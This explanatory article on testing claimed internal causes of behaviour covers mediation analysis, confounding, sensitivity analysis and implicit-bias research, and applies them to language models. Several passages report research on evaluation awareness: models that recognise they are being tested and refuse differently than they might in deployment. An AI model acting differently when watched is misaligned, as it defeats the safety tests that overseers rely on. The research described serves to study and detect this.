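# Testing claimed internal causes of behaviour in people and AI models: mediation analysis, interventions, negative controls and natural experiments

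## What it means for an internal variable to carry an effect

People often explain behaviour by something inside the person or system that produces it. A pollster attributes a vote to an attitude, a neurologist attributes an outburst to a damaged brain region, and researchers who study language models (the neural networks behind chatbots) attribute an answer to something the network computed before giving it. These explanations are causal claims about an internal variable, and they can be false even when the variable exists, has been measured well and correlates strongly with the behaviour. Statisticians, epidemiologists and psychologists have developed several ways to test such claims, chiefly mediation analysis, direct intervention on the variable, negative controls and natural experiments. Researchers now apply the same tests to neural networks.

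Suppose a woman reads a warning notice on a ladder and declines to climb it, and a colleague says she refused because she was afraid. Suppose also that a language model receives a harmful request, below a note stating that the prompt is part of an evaluation, and declines to help. A researcher says the model refused because it knew it was being tested. In both claims, the external cause, X, is the notice or the note, and the outcome, Y, is the refusal. The fear or the recognition of a test is the proposed mediator, M, which is a variable through which a cause has some or all of its effect on an outcome.

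Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested rather than used *evaluation awareness*, whether or not the model states it. Whether this awareness carries an effect matters for safety testing. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* that safety tests assume behaviour under evaluation approximates behaviour in deployment. If a refusal depends on the model recognising the test, the model may not refuse the same request in deployment.

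### Three structures behind one correlation

Suppose that people who feel afraid refuse 80% of the time and people who don't feel afraid refuse 20% of the time. At least three causal structures could produce these figures.

In a chain, the notice frightens the woman and the fear makes her refuse to climb. The fear might instead be a by-product. The notice tells her that a rung has cracked, and she refuses for that reason alone, although the notice also frightens her. Or a bad night's sleep could have made her both fearful and unwilling to climb, with the notice playing no part. Sleep is then a confounder, a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate even though neither causes the other.

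The table shows this for the simplest case, in which half of the people see the notice, half of them slept badly, independently of the notice, and fear always follows its cause.

| Structure | Refusal with fear / without | Refusal with notice / without | Refusal if someone removes the fear from everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: notice → fear → refusal | 80% / 20% | 80% / 20% | 20% |
| By-product: fear ← notice → refusal | 80% / 20% | 80% / 20% | 50% |
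| Shared cause: fear ← bad sleep → refusal | 80% / 20% | 50% / 50% | 50% |

Data on fear and refusal alone cannot distinguish the three structures. Assigning the notice at random can identify the shared cause, because the notice then has no effect, but it cannot distinguish the chain from the by-product. That requires changing the fear itself. Real cases are harder because the structures mix. For example, a notice may affect both fear and refusal while sleep also affects both. An experimenter would then find that the notice changes fear and refusal, and that the two correlate even among people who all saw the notice, but fear might still have no effect on refusal.

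*Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how language models' own values bias their answers, includes an example of this situation. In one test, every prompt began with a sentence saying that it was part of an evaluation designed to test behaviour. In almost all the models, the sentence increased written remarks about being evaluated and reduced the bias. In the models for which the paper displays the comparison, answers with such remarks were also less biased than answers without them. This pattern would arise if the sentence made the models aware of being evaluated and that awareness reduced the bias. It would also arise if the sentence prompted more careful answers by some other route and separately gave the models something to remark on.

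*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence from studies that manipulate the remarks themselves as mixed. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that stated awareness had limited causal effect on benchmark behaviour in open-weight reasoning models, whereas Aranguri and Bloom found that it inflated refusal rates in one model, Kimi K2.5, on the FORTRESS benchmark. Stated awareness is also only one candidate for M. A model might recognise a test without writing so, and that recognition could cause the behaviour, with any remark being a by-product.

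### Potential outcomes and the effects they define

Statisticians define "carries" precisely using potential outcomes, an idea that goes back to Jerzy Neyman in 1923. A potential outcome is the value a variable would take in a particular case if somebody set the cause to a particular value, whether or not anybody did. Y(1) is what the woman would do with the notice on the ladder, and Y(0) is what she would do without it. Her fear has potential values too, M(1) with the notice and M(0) without it. Since her behaviour may depend on both the notice and her fear, Y(x, m) is what she would do if the notice were set to x and her fear to m. Setting her fear to the value it would have taken anyway changes nothing, so Y(1) is the same as Y(1, M(1)).

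The total effect is the whole change in the outcome when the cause changes, Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe it for this woman on this occasion, because she either saw the notice or did not. But an experimenter can estimate the average effect by assigning the notice at random in a large group and comparing average outcomes with and without it. Each effect below can also be defined for a single case or as an average over a population, and the evidence nearly always concerns the average.

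A direct effect is the part of an effect that does not pass through the mediator, so defining it requires specifying how the mediator is held fixed. One way is to set M to a chosen level m for everyone and then change X. The resulting difference, Y(1, m) − Y(0, m), is the controlled direct effect, which Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, trace to a 1986 paper by the epidemiologist James Robins. Its value can differ for each m. It has no indirect counterpart, because fixing M blocks the path through M, but there is no variable to fix that would block the direct path.

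Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, gave a subtler answer. Leave each person's mediator at the level it would have had without the cause, and then switch the cause on:

Natural direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

For the woman, this compares her behaviour with and without the notice while her fear stays at whatever it would have been had she never read it. Robins and Greenland called the quantity the pure direct effect. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), kept the definition, changed "pure" to "natural", and defined an effect for the other path by the opposite manoeuvre, in which the cause stays off and the mediator moves as if the cause were on:

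Natural indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

Here the woman never sees the notice, but somehow comes to feel exactly as much fear as it would have given her.

Pearl argues that practical questions often have this half-and-half form, even though it sounds contrived. His main example is sex discrimination in hiring, where sex may influence the decision directly or through qualifications. With men as the baseline, the natural direct effect is the change in men's hiring if employers treated their applications as though women had sent them. The natural indirect effect is the change if employers still treated them as men but they had the qualifications that women have. A court hearing a discrimination case is concerned with the direct effect, while a government choosing between a campaign against prejudice and a reform of education wants to know both.

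A mediator can carry an effect even when the total effect is zero. Pearl illustrates this with another example, borrowed from the philosopher Germund Hesslow. A birth-control pill may cause thrombosis directly, but it also prevents pregnancies, which themselves make thrombosis more likely. If the two effects were equal in size, they would cancel out and a trial would find no total effect.

### Two worked examples

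Suppose the notice raises fear by 0.5 on some scale, each unit of fear raises the tendency to refuse by 0.4, and the notice adds 0.1 to that tendency by itself:

M = 0.5X + (other influences on fear)

Y = 0.1X + 0.4M + (other influences on refusal)

The other influences are the same on both sides of every comparison and cancel, so we can set them to zero. Fear is then M(0) = 0 without the notice and M(1) = 0.5 with it. With the notice and the fear it brings, Y is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3. Without either, Y is 0, so the total effect is 0.3. With the notice but without the extra fear, Y is 0.1, which is the direct effect. With the extra fear but no notice, Y is 0.2, which is the indirect effect. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total, so it makes sense to say that fear carries two thirds of the effect.

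The direct and indirect effects add up to the total in the linear equations because a unit of fear has the same effect whether or not the notice is there. They need not add up when the outcome requires both the cause and the mediator, as in Y = X × M with M = X. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin if and only if a doctor gives him a certain treatment, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. If he is treated, he takes the aspirin and recovers, so the total effect is 1. If he is treated but his aspirin is kept at its untreated level, which is none, he stays ill, so the natural direct effect is 0. If he is not treated but is given the aspirin he would have taken with the treatment, he also stays ill, so the natural indirect effect is 0.

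| Effect | Definition | Straight-line example | X × M example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 0.3 | 1 |
| Controlled direct, M held at 0 | Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) | 0.1 | 0 |
| Controlled direct, M held at 1 | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) | 0.1 | 1 |
| Natural direct | Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 0.1 | 0 |
| Natural indirect | Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total indirect | Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) | 0.2 | 1 |

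The last row shows another quantity that Robins and Greenland defined, the effect of changing the mediator while the cause is already on. This quantity and the natural direct effect always add up to the total effect. Pearl's natural indirect effect is the effect of changing the mediator while the cause is off. The two measures agree in the straight-line example, but for the aspirin patient, the share carried by M is 100% by one measure and zero by the other.

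Both figures are correct. *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (Pearl, 2014) distinguishes the part of an effect *owed to* mediation, which would vanish if the mediator could not respond to the cause, from the part *explained by* mediation, which the mediator's response would produce on its own. All of the patient's recovery is owed to the aspirin, but the aspirin alone explains none of it. When cause and mediator interact like this, "the share carried by M" has no single value.

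Feng and colleagues suppressed a set of neurons in a model called QwQ-32B and saw refusals fall. They attributed only 4–10% of the fall to the loss of the model's written remarks about being tested. Before comparing this percentage with one from another study, a reader needs to know which contrast each one estimates and whether the causal paths interact.

It also matters for the colleague's remark about the ladder. "She refused because she was afraid" most naturally means that she would have climbed if the notice had been there but had not made her afraid. It could also mean that the same fear would have stopped her without a notice, but the first reading can be true even if the second is false. The researcher's claim about the model has the same two readings. An experiment that removes the model's recognition of a test addresses the first, and one that induces that recognition addresses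 the second.

### Observing an outcome from two worlds

Both natural effects depend on Y(1, M(0)), a person's behaviour with the notice but with the fear she would have felt without it. An experimenter who shows her the notice never observes that level of fear. Robins and Greenland showed that randomly assigning the cause is therefore not enough to separate direct from indirect effects, even in a crossover trial, where each person gets both conditions in turn. According to Pearl's 2014 article, randomly assigning the mediator as well does not in general solve the problem. This discovery, he writes, led researchers to abandon natural effects for nine years, until his 2001 paper set out assumptions under which they could be estimated from data. The usual assumption today is sequential ignorability, that neither the cause nor the mediator shares an unmeasured confounder with what follows it.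 Richardson and Rotnitzky record a standing objection that part of what Pearl assumed links quantities from two incompatible worlds, so no randomised experiment could test it, even in principle.

Neural networks are easier to test. An experimenter can run the network on the prompt without the note, save an internal value, then run it again with the note and replace the new value with the saved one. The output of the second run is Y(1, M(0)), so the experimenter computes this quantity instead of inferring it. Researchers call this procedure activation patching.

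The notation Y(x, m) makes sense only if "set M to m" describes a definite operation. For a person it may not, since reassurance and a sedative might both lower the woman's fear but leave her in different states. In a network the operation is definite, because it overwrites certain numbers with others, but it can be unclear whether those numbers are the model's recognition of a test or only accompany it.

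### The parts of a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of *layers*, several dozen in a large model. Each layer computes something from the lists and adds the result to them. Engineers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model produces a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Models built for reasoning write reasoning text, called a *chain of thought*, before the answer.

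Training fixes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how each layer computes its output. An *activation* is a number, or list of numbers, that the network computes while processing an input, so it changes from one input to the next. Feng and colleagues use *neuron* to mean a single such number inside a layer. Multiplying that number by a fixed list of weights gives the neuron's contribution to the residual stream. One can picture any such list as a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions and measure how far an activation lies along it.

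A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) explains that researchers train probes for evaluation awareness either on pairs of prompts that state the situation outright (the model is talking to a real user, or to an AI evaluator) or on reasoning text in which a model remarks on being tested. Feng and colleagues used a set of questions about testing and deployment. For each of 280 prompts, they supplied one answer that fitted testing and one that fitted deployment, recorded the activations for both, and averaged the differences between them into one direction. On 120 further prompts, the best layer's probe scored 0.814, which means that it would rank a random testing text above a random deployment text about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They chose the layer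 by its score on those same 120 prompts, so the figure may slightly overstate the probe's performance.

Even a perfect probe would show only that the activations contain information about testing. It would not show that anything later in the network uses that information, because a probe can also perfectly decode an unused by-product.

Mediation analysis uses measurements of X, M and Y over many cases to estimate, under assumptions about confounders, how much of the effect passes through M. Direct intervention changes M, in a person or in a network, to see whether behaviour changes. A negative control repeats the comparison where the claimed cause cannot act, so any effect found there must come from something else. A natural experiment uses variation that no researcher assigned but that is close to random with respect to the outcome. If that variation is used to test some other variable,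 the test relies on the exclusion restriction, which is the assumption that the variation affects the outcome only through the variable being tested.

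## Estimating an indirect effect from measurements of people

A researcher can't overwrite a person's fear with a saved value, but she can measure it. Suppose she puts the notice on the ladder for a random half of 1,000 people, asks everyone to rate their fear, and then scores how reluctant each person is to climb. She can then use mediation analysis to try to estimate the direct and indirect effects from these three variables.

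### Three regressions and a product

A regression finds the weights that best predict one variable from others. Each weight, or coefficient, is the difference in the predicted outcome between people who differ by one unit on that variable and match on everything else in the equation. Rijnhart, Lamp and colleagues (2021), in *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, write the standard procedure as three regressions:

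Y = i₁ + cX + error

M = i₂ + aX + error

Y = i₃ + c′X + bM + error

The i terms are constants. The coefficient c estimates the total effect of the notice, and a estimates its effect on fear. In the last equation, b is the difference in reluctance associated with a one-unit difference in fear among people in the same condition, and c′ is the difference the notice still makes among people who are equally afraid. Researchers who did not randomise X add the measured confounders to every equation.

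In 1986, the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny popularised a way of reading these equations as a sequence of significance tests. The researcher checks that c, a and b all differ from zero and that c′ is smaller than c. If c′ is not significant, many researchers claim "full" mediation. Kangaslampi (2020), in *Uncovering psychological mechanisms mediating the effects of drugs*, objects that a minuscule change in an estimate can move it across the significance threshold. Requiring a significant total effect also excludes cases like the birth-control pill, where the direct and indirect effects may cancel out.

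Later methodologists recommended estimating the indirect effect itself, as the product of a and b. In the straight-line example above, that is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. In linear regressions, this equals c − c′, the amount by which the notice's coefficient falls when the researcher adds fear to the regression. The two calculations can give different results when the outcome is yes or no and the researcher uses logistic regression.

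She also needs a margin of error. The usual formula assumes that estimates from repeated samples would form a symmetrical bell curve, but products of coefficients often don't. Most methodologists therefore prefer methods such as the bootstrap. The researcher draws 1,000 people at random from her data, returning each to the pool before the next draw, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. She reruns the regressions on this sample, records ab, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the recorded products is her interval, and if it excludes zero, she reports an indirect effect. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for mistakes in the causal structure she assumed.

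### Simulating the missing potential outcome

Kosuke Imai, Luke Keele and Dustin Tingley proposed a more general estimator in 2010, which starts from the natural effects instead of the coefficients. The researcher fits one model that predicts fear from the notice and another that predicts reluctance from the notice and fear. Neither model has to be linear, and fear can have a larger effect on reluctance when the notice is present. For each person, she simulates fear with and without the notice, M(1) and M(0), and enters both values into the second model to simulate the potential outcomes. These include Y(1, M(0)), which researchers can't observe in any trial. She then calculates the differences between potential outcomes that define the natural effects and averages them over everybody. To get a confidence interval, she repeats the procedure with coefficients drawn to reflect their uncertainty,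 or on bootstrap samples.

In linear models without an interaction, this method gives the same answer as ab. It has an advantage with yes-or-no outcomes and with interactions, where the older formulas are ambiguous. But the simulated Y(1, M(0)) is based on other people who saw the notice and happened to be less afraid. They can stand in for the woman only if they resemble her in every other respect that matters.

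### Why randomising the cause is not enough

This substitution works if sequential ignorability holds, which requires two things. First, among people with the same measured characteristics, the notice must be unrelated to the fear and reluctance they would have under either condition. Second, among people with the same characteristics who are also in the same condition, their actual level of fear must be unrelated to how they would behave at any given level of fear.

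Rijnhart and colleagues break the requirement into four conditions. There must be no unmeasured confounder of X and Y, of X and M, or of M and Y, and X must not affect any confounder of M and Y. Randomising X secures the first two conditions. The total effect needs only the first, so a trial that randomises X can estimate it. The trial does not secure the last two conditions, because it does not randomise people's fear (M).

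A case with made-up numbers shows how much this matters. Let U be something that varies between people, such as how badly they slept, and suppose that

M = 0.5X + U + noise

Y = 0.3X + U + noise

X is random, and U and the two noise terms are independent with variance 1. Fear does not appear in the equation for Y, so changing fear would not change reluctance. The true indirect effect is therefore zero, and the direct effect is 0.3.

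| Quantity | True effect | Coefficient the regressions converge on | Standard error with 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice on reluctance (c) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Notice on fear (a) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Fear on reluctance (b) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Notice on reluctance, same fear (c′) | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Indirect effect (ab) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

A typical sample would pass all of Baron and Kenny's tests. The total effect is more than three standard errors from zero, a and b are even further from zero, and c′ is well within one standard error of zero. The researcher would conclude that fear fully mediates the effect, or that it carries 0.25 out of 0.3. Her 95% interval for the indirect effect would run from about 0.16 to 0.34. With 100,000 people it would narrow to about 0.24 to 0.26, so more data would make her more confident in a false result. Imai and colleagues' estimator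 would also give 0.25.

Among people in the same condition, half of the variation in fear comes from U and half from noise. Somebody who is one unit more afraid than average therefore has, on average, half a unit more U, and U raises reluctance one for one, so the estimate of b is 0.5. The estimate of c′ is wrong because comparing people at equal levels of fear undoes the balance in U that randomisation created between the two groups. If two people are equally afraid but only one saw the notice, the notice supplied 0.5 of her fear, so her U and noise together must be 0.5 lower than the other person's. On average, half of that shortfall is in U, which makes her 0.25 less reluctant and hides most of the notice's direct effect of 0.3.

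Kangaslampi notes that researchers usually cannot manipulate the mediator, so omitted variables can still influence both it and the outcome, typically in a way that overstates mediation. This problem is the central complaint of a 2010 critique by John Bullock, Donald Green and Shang Ha, subtitled "Don't expect an easy answer".

### Reversed arrows, measurement error and side effects of the cause

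The outcome may also influence the mediator. Suppose the notice (X) makes people reluctant (Y), and they then infer from their reluctance that they must be afraid (M). Let Y = 0.3X + noise and M = 0.8Y + noise, where both noise terms again have variance 1. The regressions give an indirect effect of 0.12, or 39% of the total, although fear has no effect on reluctance. The mistake can't be detected from how well the model fits, because with three variables and an arrow between every pair, either order reproduces the observed correlations perfectly.

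Kangaslampi found this ambiguity in several studies of psychedelic drugs. One proposed that the drugs improve mood by making people feel socially connected, but good mood might equally make people feel connected. Another proposed that they relieve depression by increasing psychological flexibility, but relief from depression could just as plausibly increase flexibility. He recommends measuring the relevant variables at least three times if the claim is that a drug changed the mediator, which then changed the outcome. Measuring in the right order doesn't remove confounders. For example, somebody who already disliked ladders last week may be both more afraid today and more reluctant to climb one tomorrow.

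Measurement error can bias the result in either direction. Random error in the mediator usually shrinks the estimated indirect effect. In one version of the ladder example, fear really does carry 0.2 of a total effect of 0.3. If half of the variation in fear ratings within each condition is random error, the estimate of a stays at 0.5 but the estimate of b falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The indirect effect then appears to be 0.1 and the direct effect 0.2, so fear's apparent share drops from two thirds to one third.

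Error in a confounder has the opposite result. In the example where fear does nothing, suppose the researcher asks people how they slept, but half of the variation in their answers is error. Adding the answers to her equations lowers the false indirect effect only from 0.25 to 0.17. Cole and Preacher (2014), in *Manifest Variable Path Analysis*, warn that error spread through a dataset can make many coefficients too large or too small, and that even a little error can make a valid model look invalid. Models that estimate each variable from several imperfect indicators can reduce the bias, although Kangaslampi notes that they make the estimates less precise.

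A harder problem arises when the cause has a side effect that influences both the mediator and the outcome. The notice might make people inspect the ladder, and what they see might both frighten and deter them. If a researcher leaves inspection out of her equations, it is an unmeasured confounder of fear and reluctance. If she measures it perfectly and includes it, she can recover every path, provided that all the effects are linear and the same for everybody. Otherwise, even perfect measurement does not generally identify the natural effects. Y(1, M(0)) combines the behaviour of a person who has inspected the ladder with the fear that person would have felt without inspecting it, and nobody can observe how the two are related in one person. Rijnhart and colleagues call the assumption that there are no such confounders a strong one, since most causes have more than one mediator.

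### Asking how much confounding it would take

Sensitivity analysis replaces the assumption of no confounding with a range of assumptions. Imai and colleagues express the amount of confounding as ρ, the correlation between the error in the equation for M and the error in the full equation for Y. Sequential ignorability implies that ρ is zero. For linear models without an interaction, the indirect effect at any other value is

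a × (s_Y / s_M) × [r − ρ√((1 − r²) / (1 − ρ²))]

where r is the correlation between M and Y among people in the same condition, and s_Y and s_M are the standard deviations of Y and M within a condition. In the confounding example a and r are both 0.5 and the standard deviations are equal.

| Assumed ρ | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
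| 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | −0.07 | 0.37 |

The true value of ρ here is 0.5, because U supplies half of the variance of each error. The researcher can't tell this from the data, since every row fits them equally well. She learns only that the indirect effect remains if ρ is below 0.5 and disappears at 0.5. The effect always disappears when ρ equals r, so weak confounding is enough to account for a weak correlation between mediator and outcome. To argue whether a ρ of that size is plausible, she needs other knowledge, such as the strength of the confounders she did measure. Negative values of ρ matter too, because a confounder that raises M and lowers Y can conceal a real indirect effect.

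Few researchers take this step. Rijnhart and colleagues reviewed 174 observational studies in epidemiology, published between 2015 and 2019, that used mediation analysis as a main method. Of these, 123 (71%) relied on the traditional procedures. Most adjusted for measured confounders, but most did not analyse how sensitive their results were to unmeasured ones or check for an interaction between cause and mediator. In accounting, where the number of papers using such models has surged, Lennox and Payne-Mann (2023) argue in *Losing our way?* that many authors present path analysis as strengthening their causal inferences when they are assuming potential problems away.

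Progress has also been slow in brain research. In *Enhancing causal inference in population-based neuroimaging data in children and adolescents*, Visontay, Squeglia and colleagues (2024) looked for studies that used any of a set of causal inference methods, including causal mediation analysis, and found eight. Most used propensity scores, which balance groups by each person's estimated probability of exposure. Many of the other methods did not appear in any of the studies.

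### Using mediation analysis to screen candidates

Visontay and colleagues also show why researchers still use observational data. It would be unethical to assign teenagers to binge drink for two years to study the effects on their brains. Where researchers can experiment on the mediator, mediation analysis can help them choose which experiment to run.

Mediation analysis is most reliable for ruling out candidate mediators. When X is randomly assigned, the estimate of a does not depend on sequential ignorability. If a large trial shows that the notice does not change average fear, fear is a poor candidate for the mediator, however strongly it correlates with refusal. The exception is when the notice frightens some people and calms others, and the two effects cancel out in the average.

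The candidates that X does change can then be ranked by the size of ab and by the value of ρ that would reduce it to zero, but this ranking is weaker evidence. In the examples above, the estimated indirect effect was 0.25 for a mediator that had no effect, while poor measurement reduced the estimate for a real mediator from 0.2 to 0.1. A researcher who used the ranking to choose one variable for an experiment would have chosen the wrong one. Kangaslampi accepts that imperfect designs may still give useful answers, but he quotes the psychologist Warren Tryon, who wrote that "mediation is to mechanism what correlation is to cause", and wants experimental evidence that the mechanism affects the outcome.

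### Do changes in implicit bias change behaviour?

Research on implicit bias includes an unusually large test of a mediation claim. Psychologists use *implicit measures* to assess associations without asking people about them. In the best-known task, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), people sort faces and words as quickly as they can. In one condition, Black faces share a response key with bad words, and White faces share one with good words. In the other, the pairings are reversed. The score compares people's speed in the two conditions. Many researchers have argued that the associations behind such scores cause discrimination, largely because the scores correlate with behaviour. If they are right, a procedure that weakens these associations should change behaviour by doing so.

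*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 experiments with about 87,400 participants. Each experiment randomly assigned people to different procedures and then gave them an implicit task. About two thirds of the experiments concerned relations between social groups, and others concerned topics such as drinking or phobias. Because the experiments compared different sets of procedures, the paper used network meta-analysis, which also draws on indirect comparisons. If some studies compare A with B and others compare A with C, the difference between their results indicates how B compares with C.

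The table gives the effect of each type of procedure on implicit measures, compared with a neutral condition, in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean less bias.

| Procedure | Example | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal to weaken bias | Reminding people of norms against prejudice | −0.29 (−0.37 to −0.21) |
| Weaken association directly | Pictures of admired Black and despised White people | −0.23 (−0.30 to −0.16) |
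| Weaken association indirectly | Taking a Black person's perspective | −0.23 (−0.30 to −0.16) |
| Strengthen association directly | Pictures of admired White and disliked Black people | 0.21 (0.13 to 0.28) |
| Strengthen association indirectly | Evoking a mindset that supports the bias | 0.14 (0.04 to 0.24) |
| Goal to strengthen bias | A goal to respond in line with the bias | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.28) |
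| Deplete mental resources | Keeping a long number in mind | 0.24 (0.07 to 0.40) |
| Threat | Expecting to give a speech before judges | 0.08 (−0.02 to 0.18) |
| Affirmation | Thinking about a value one's group holds | −0.02 (−0.20 to 0.17) |
| Positive mood or emotion | Mood induction | −0.06 (−0.24 to 0.11) |
| Negative mood or emotion | Mood induction | −0.12 (−0.31 to 0.07) |

So implicit measures can change, but only slightly, and tests for publication bias suggested that even these figures may be too high. Fewer than a fifth of the samples included a behavioural task, such as how close participants sat to a Black person or how much they intended to drink. Directly weakening an association changed behaviour by −0.10, with an interval from −0.20 to −0.01. Threat was the only other type of procedure with a significant effect on behaviour. It changed behaviour by 0.39, but its effect on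 the implicit measures in the same analysis was 0.05, which was indistinguishable from zero. By the screening argument above, the implicit measures are a poor candidate for the mediator of threat's effect on behaviour.

To test mediation, Forscher and colleagues used 63 samples with two conditions and complete data. For each sample, they used the correlations between the procedure, the implicit measure and the behaviour to calculate a standardised version of ab, then pooled the results. None of the indirect effects differed significantly from zero, whether the team tested them together (p = 0.64) or one by one. The results varied so little between samples that the team thought it unlikely that a subset of studies contained a real effect. A parallel analysis of 187 samples found no sign that changes in implicit measures produced changes in what people said about their attitudes.

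This test relies on sequential ignorability as much as any other, because the experimenters randomised the procedures but not the associations. However, most kinds of confounding inflate an indirect effect, so they cannot easily explain a null result. Something would have to work in the opposite direction, such as a second mediator that the same procedures changed and that cancelled the influence of the first. Forscher and colleagues could not rule this out, but they also could not name a likely candidate.

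A more concrete objection is that the measurements are unreliable. Replication Index's *Defund Implicit Bias Research* (2020), a critical blog post, cites a correlation of 0.4 between implicit tests that the same people took within a few hours, and of 0.22 to 0.30 when the tests were a few days apart. If these low figures reflect random error, the meta-analysis would have underestimated b. Brownstein, Madva and Gawronski, in *Understanding Implicit Bias*, agree that instability is a serious challenge, but argue that scores also depend on the situation, so some of the change in scores may be real. Low reliability also doesn't guarantee that an experiment will miss an effect, because a measure's reliability has no fixed relation to a study's statistical power (De Schryver, Hughes and colleagues, *Unreliable Yet Still Replicable*, 2016).

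Error in the implicit measures also cannot explain the small effects on behaviour, because those effects are estimated by comparing the behaviour of randomly assigned groups, without using the implicit measures. Forscher and colleagues note, however, that the behavioural tasks may themselves have been unreliable, since many recorded a single act.

Another reply is that the procedures moved the implicit measures too little for any change in behaviour to show. In the meta-analysis, the average correlation between implicit measures and behaviour was 0.09. If that correlation were entirely causal, a procedure that shifted the implicit measure by 0.23 standard deviations would shift behaviour by roughly 0.02 standard deviations. If only 40% of the variation in implicit scores were genuine, the shift in behaviour would be about 0.05. The null result is therefore weak evidence against an effect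 of that size, but it does count against the hope that a brief exercise which lowers somebody's IAT score will noticeably change how they act. There is little evidence about longer programmes, because only 17 of the 571 samples used procedures that took more than one session.

A changed score may not mean a changed association, either. Some of the experiments told participants to fake their answers. *Twenty Years After Implicit Association Test*, a 2022 editorial, lists other processes that affect performance, including the ability to overcome a biased association and to detect the correct response. Sherman and Klein (2021), in *The Four Deadly Sins of Implicit Attitude Research*, argue that mistaken assumptions about what the tasks measure have confused the interpretation of changes after an intervention. If a procedure altered only processes like these, its failure to change behaviour would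 tell us little about the association.

Brownstein and colleagues defend implicit measures as predictors of behaviour. In the reviews they cite, average correlations with behaviour range from 0.14 to 0.28, similar to the correlation between admission-test scores and first-year college grades. They also expect the correlation to depend on circumstances. One review of 167 studies found correlations of about 0.4 where theory predicted a strong link, as when people had little chance to deliberate, and close to zero where it predicted none. These correlations are evidence that the measures predict behaviour, but they don't establish that what is measured causes it, because a by-product can predict behaviour as well as a cause can.

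Forscher and colleagues take seriously the possibility that the associations are by-products. On what they call the "scar" interpretation, a biased environment leaves associations in the mind but causes the behaviour by other routes. They regard this account as incomplete because it does not explain why some correlations are stronger than others, and because experiments on newly formed attitudes have produced better evidence of mediation. In one pair of studies, with 732 and 621 participants, researchers randomly attributed unfamiliar policies to Democrats or Republicans. Implicit attitudes statistically accounted for the whole effect of this attribution on stated attitudes, both immediately and five days later. However, the researchers did not randomise the mediator here either, so a confounder could have produced the result. Forscher and colleagues call for a procedure with a strong and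 unambiguous effect on the associations themselves, and suggest looking for one in areas such as politics, where implicit measures, stated attitudes and behaviour correlate more closely.

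## Blocking or inducing the mediator in people

The procedure that Forscher and colleagues call for would let researchers experiment on the mediator itself. Spencer, Zanna and Fong (2005), in *Establishing a Causal Chain*, argue that psychologists should run such experiments wherever they can. They thought psychologists overused regressions in the style of Baron and Kenny, which had become the standard evidence for a psychological process, because the link from a measured mediator to the outcome remains a correlation even when the researcher has randomised the cause.

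They recommend an *experimental causal chain*, in which one experiment randomises X and shows that M changes, and a second sets M and shows that Y changes. Their example is a 1974 study by Word, Zanna and Cooper, who asked whether White interviewers' stereotypes harm Black applicants through the interviewers' manner. In the first experiment, White participants interviewed Black or White applicants, played by the researchers' assistants, and behaved more distantly towards the Black ones. In the second, White assistants interviewed White participants, copying the manner shown to either the Black or the White applicants. Participants treated more distantly did worse.

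A chain needs a mediator (M) that researchers can both measure and manipulate, and they must show that they measured and manipulated the same thing. They also can't easily tell from a chain how much of the effect of X on Y passes through M. When a process is easy to manipulate but hard to measure, Spencer and colleagues suggest interfering with it to see whether the effect of X on Y changes.

Zanna and Cooper interfered with a supposed mediator in another 1974 study. People who freely choose to write an essay against their own views tend to shift their views towards the essay, supposedly because the conflict makes them uncomfortably tense. The researchers gave people an inert pill and told some of them it would make them tense. These people could blame the pill for their tension, and their views did not shift. Such a test works only if the interference changes the mediating process and affects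 the outcome only through that process.

### Links that hold in different people

Suppose the notice raises fear by 0.5 on average in one experiment on the ladder, and each unit of fear raises reluctance by 0.4 in another. These are the figures from the straight-line example, where 0.2 of the total effect of 0.3 went through fear. They could equally come from the following population, in which the notice also adds 0.3 to everybody's reluctance directly.

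| People | Effect of notice on fear | Effect of one unit of fear on reluctance | Effect of notice through fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second half | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |

The notice frightens the first half, but their fear doesn't affect what they do. Fear would stop the second half from climbing, but the notice doesn't frighten them. On average, the notice increases fear and fear reduces climbing, yet the notice doesn't change anyone's behaviour through fear. Multiplying the two averages gives 0.2, which is right only if how much the notice frightens people is uncorrelated with how much fear affects their behaviour.

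Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013) point out in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* that the average indirect effect can even have the opposite sign from the one the two average effects suggest. Suppose the notice raises fear by 2 in half of the people, and each unit of fear lowers their reluctance by 0.4. In the other half, the notice lowers fear by 1, and each unit of fear raises reluctance by 1.2. The average effect of the notice on fear is again 0.5, and the average effect of each unit of fear on reluctance is again 0.4, but the average indirect effect is −1.

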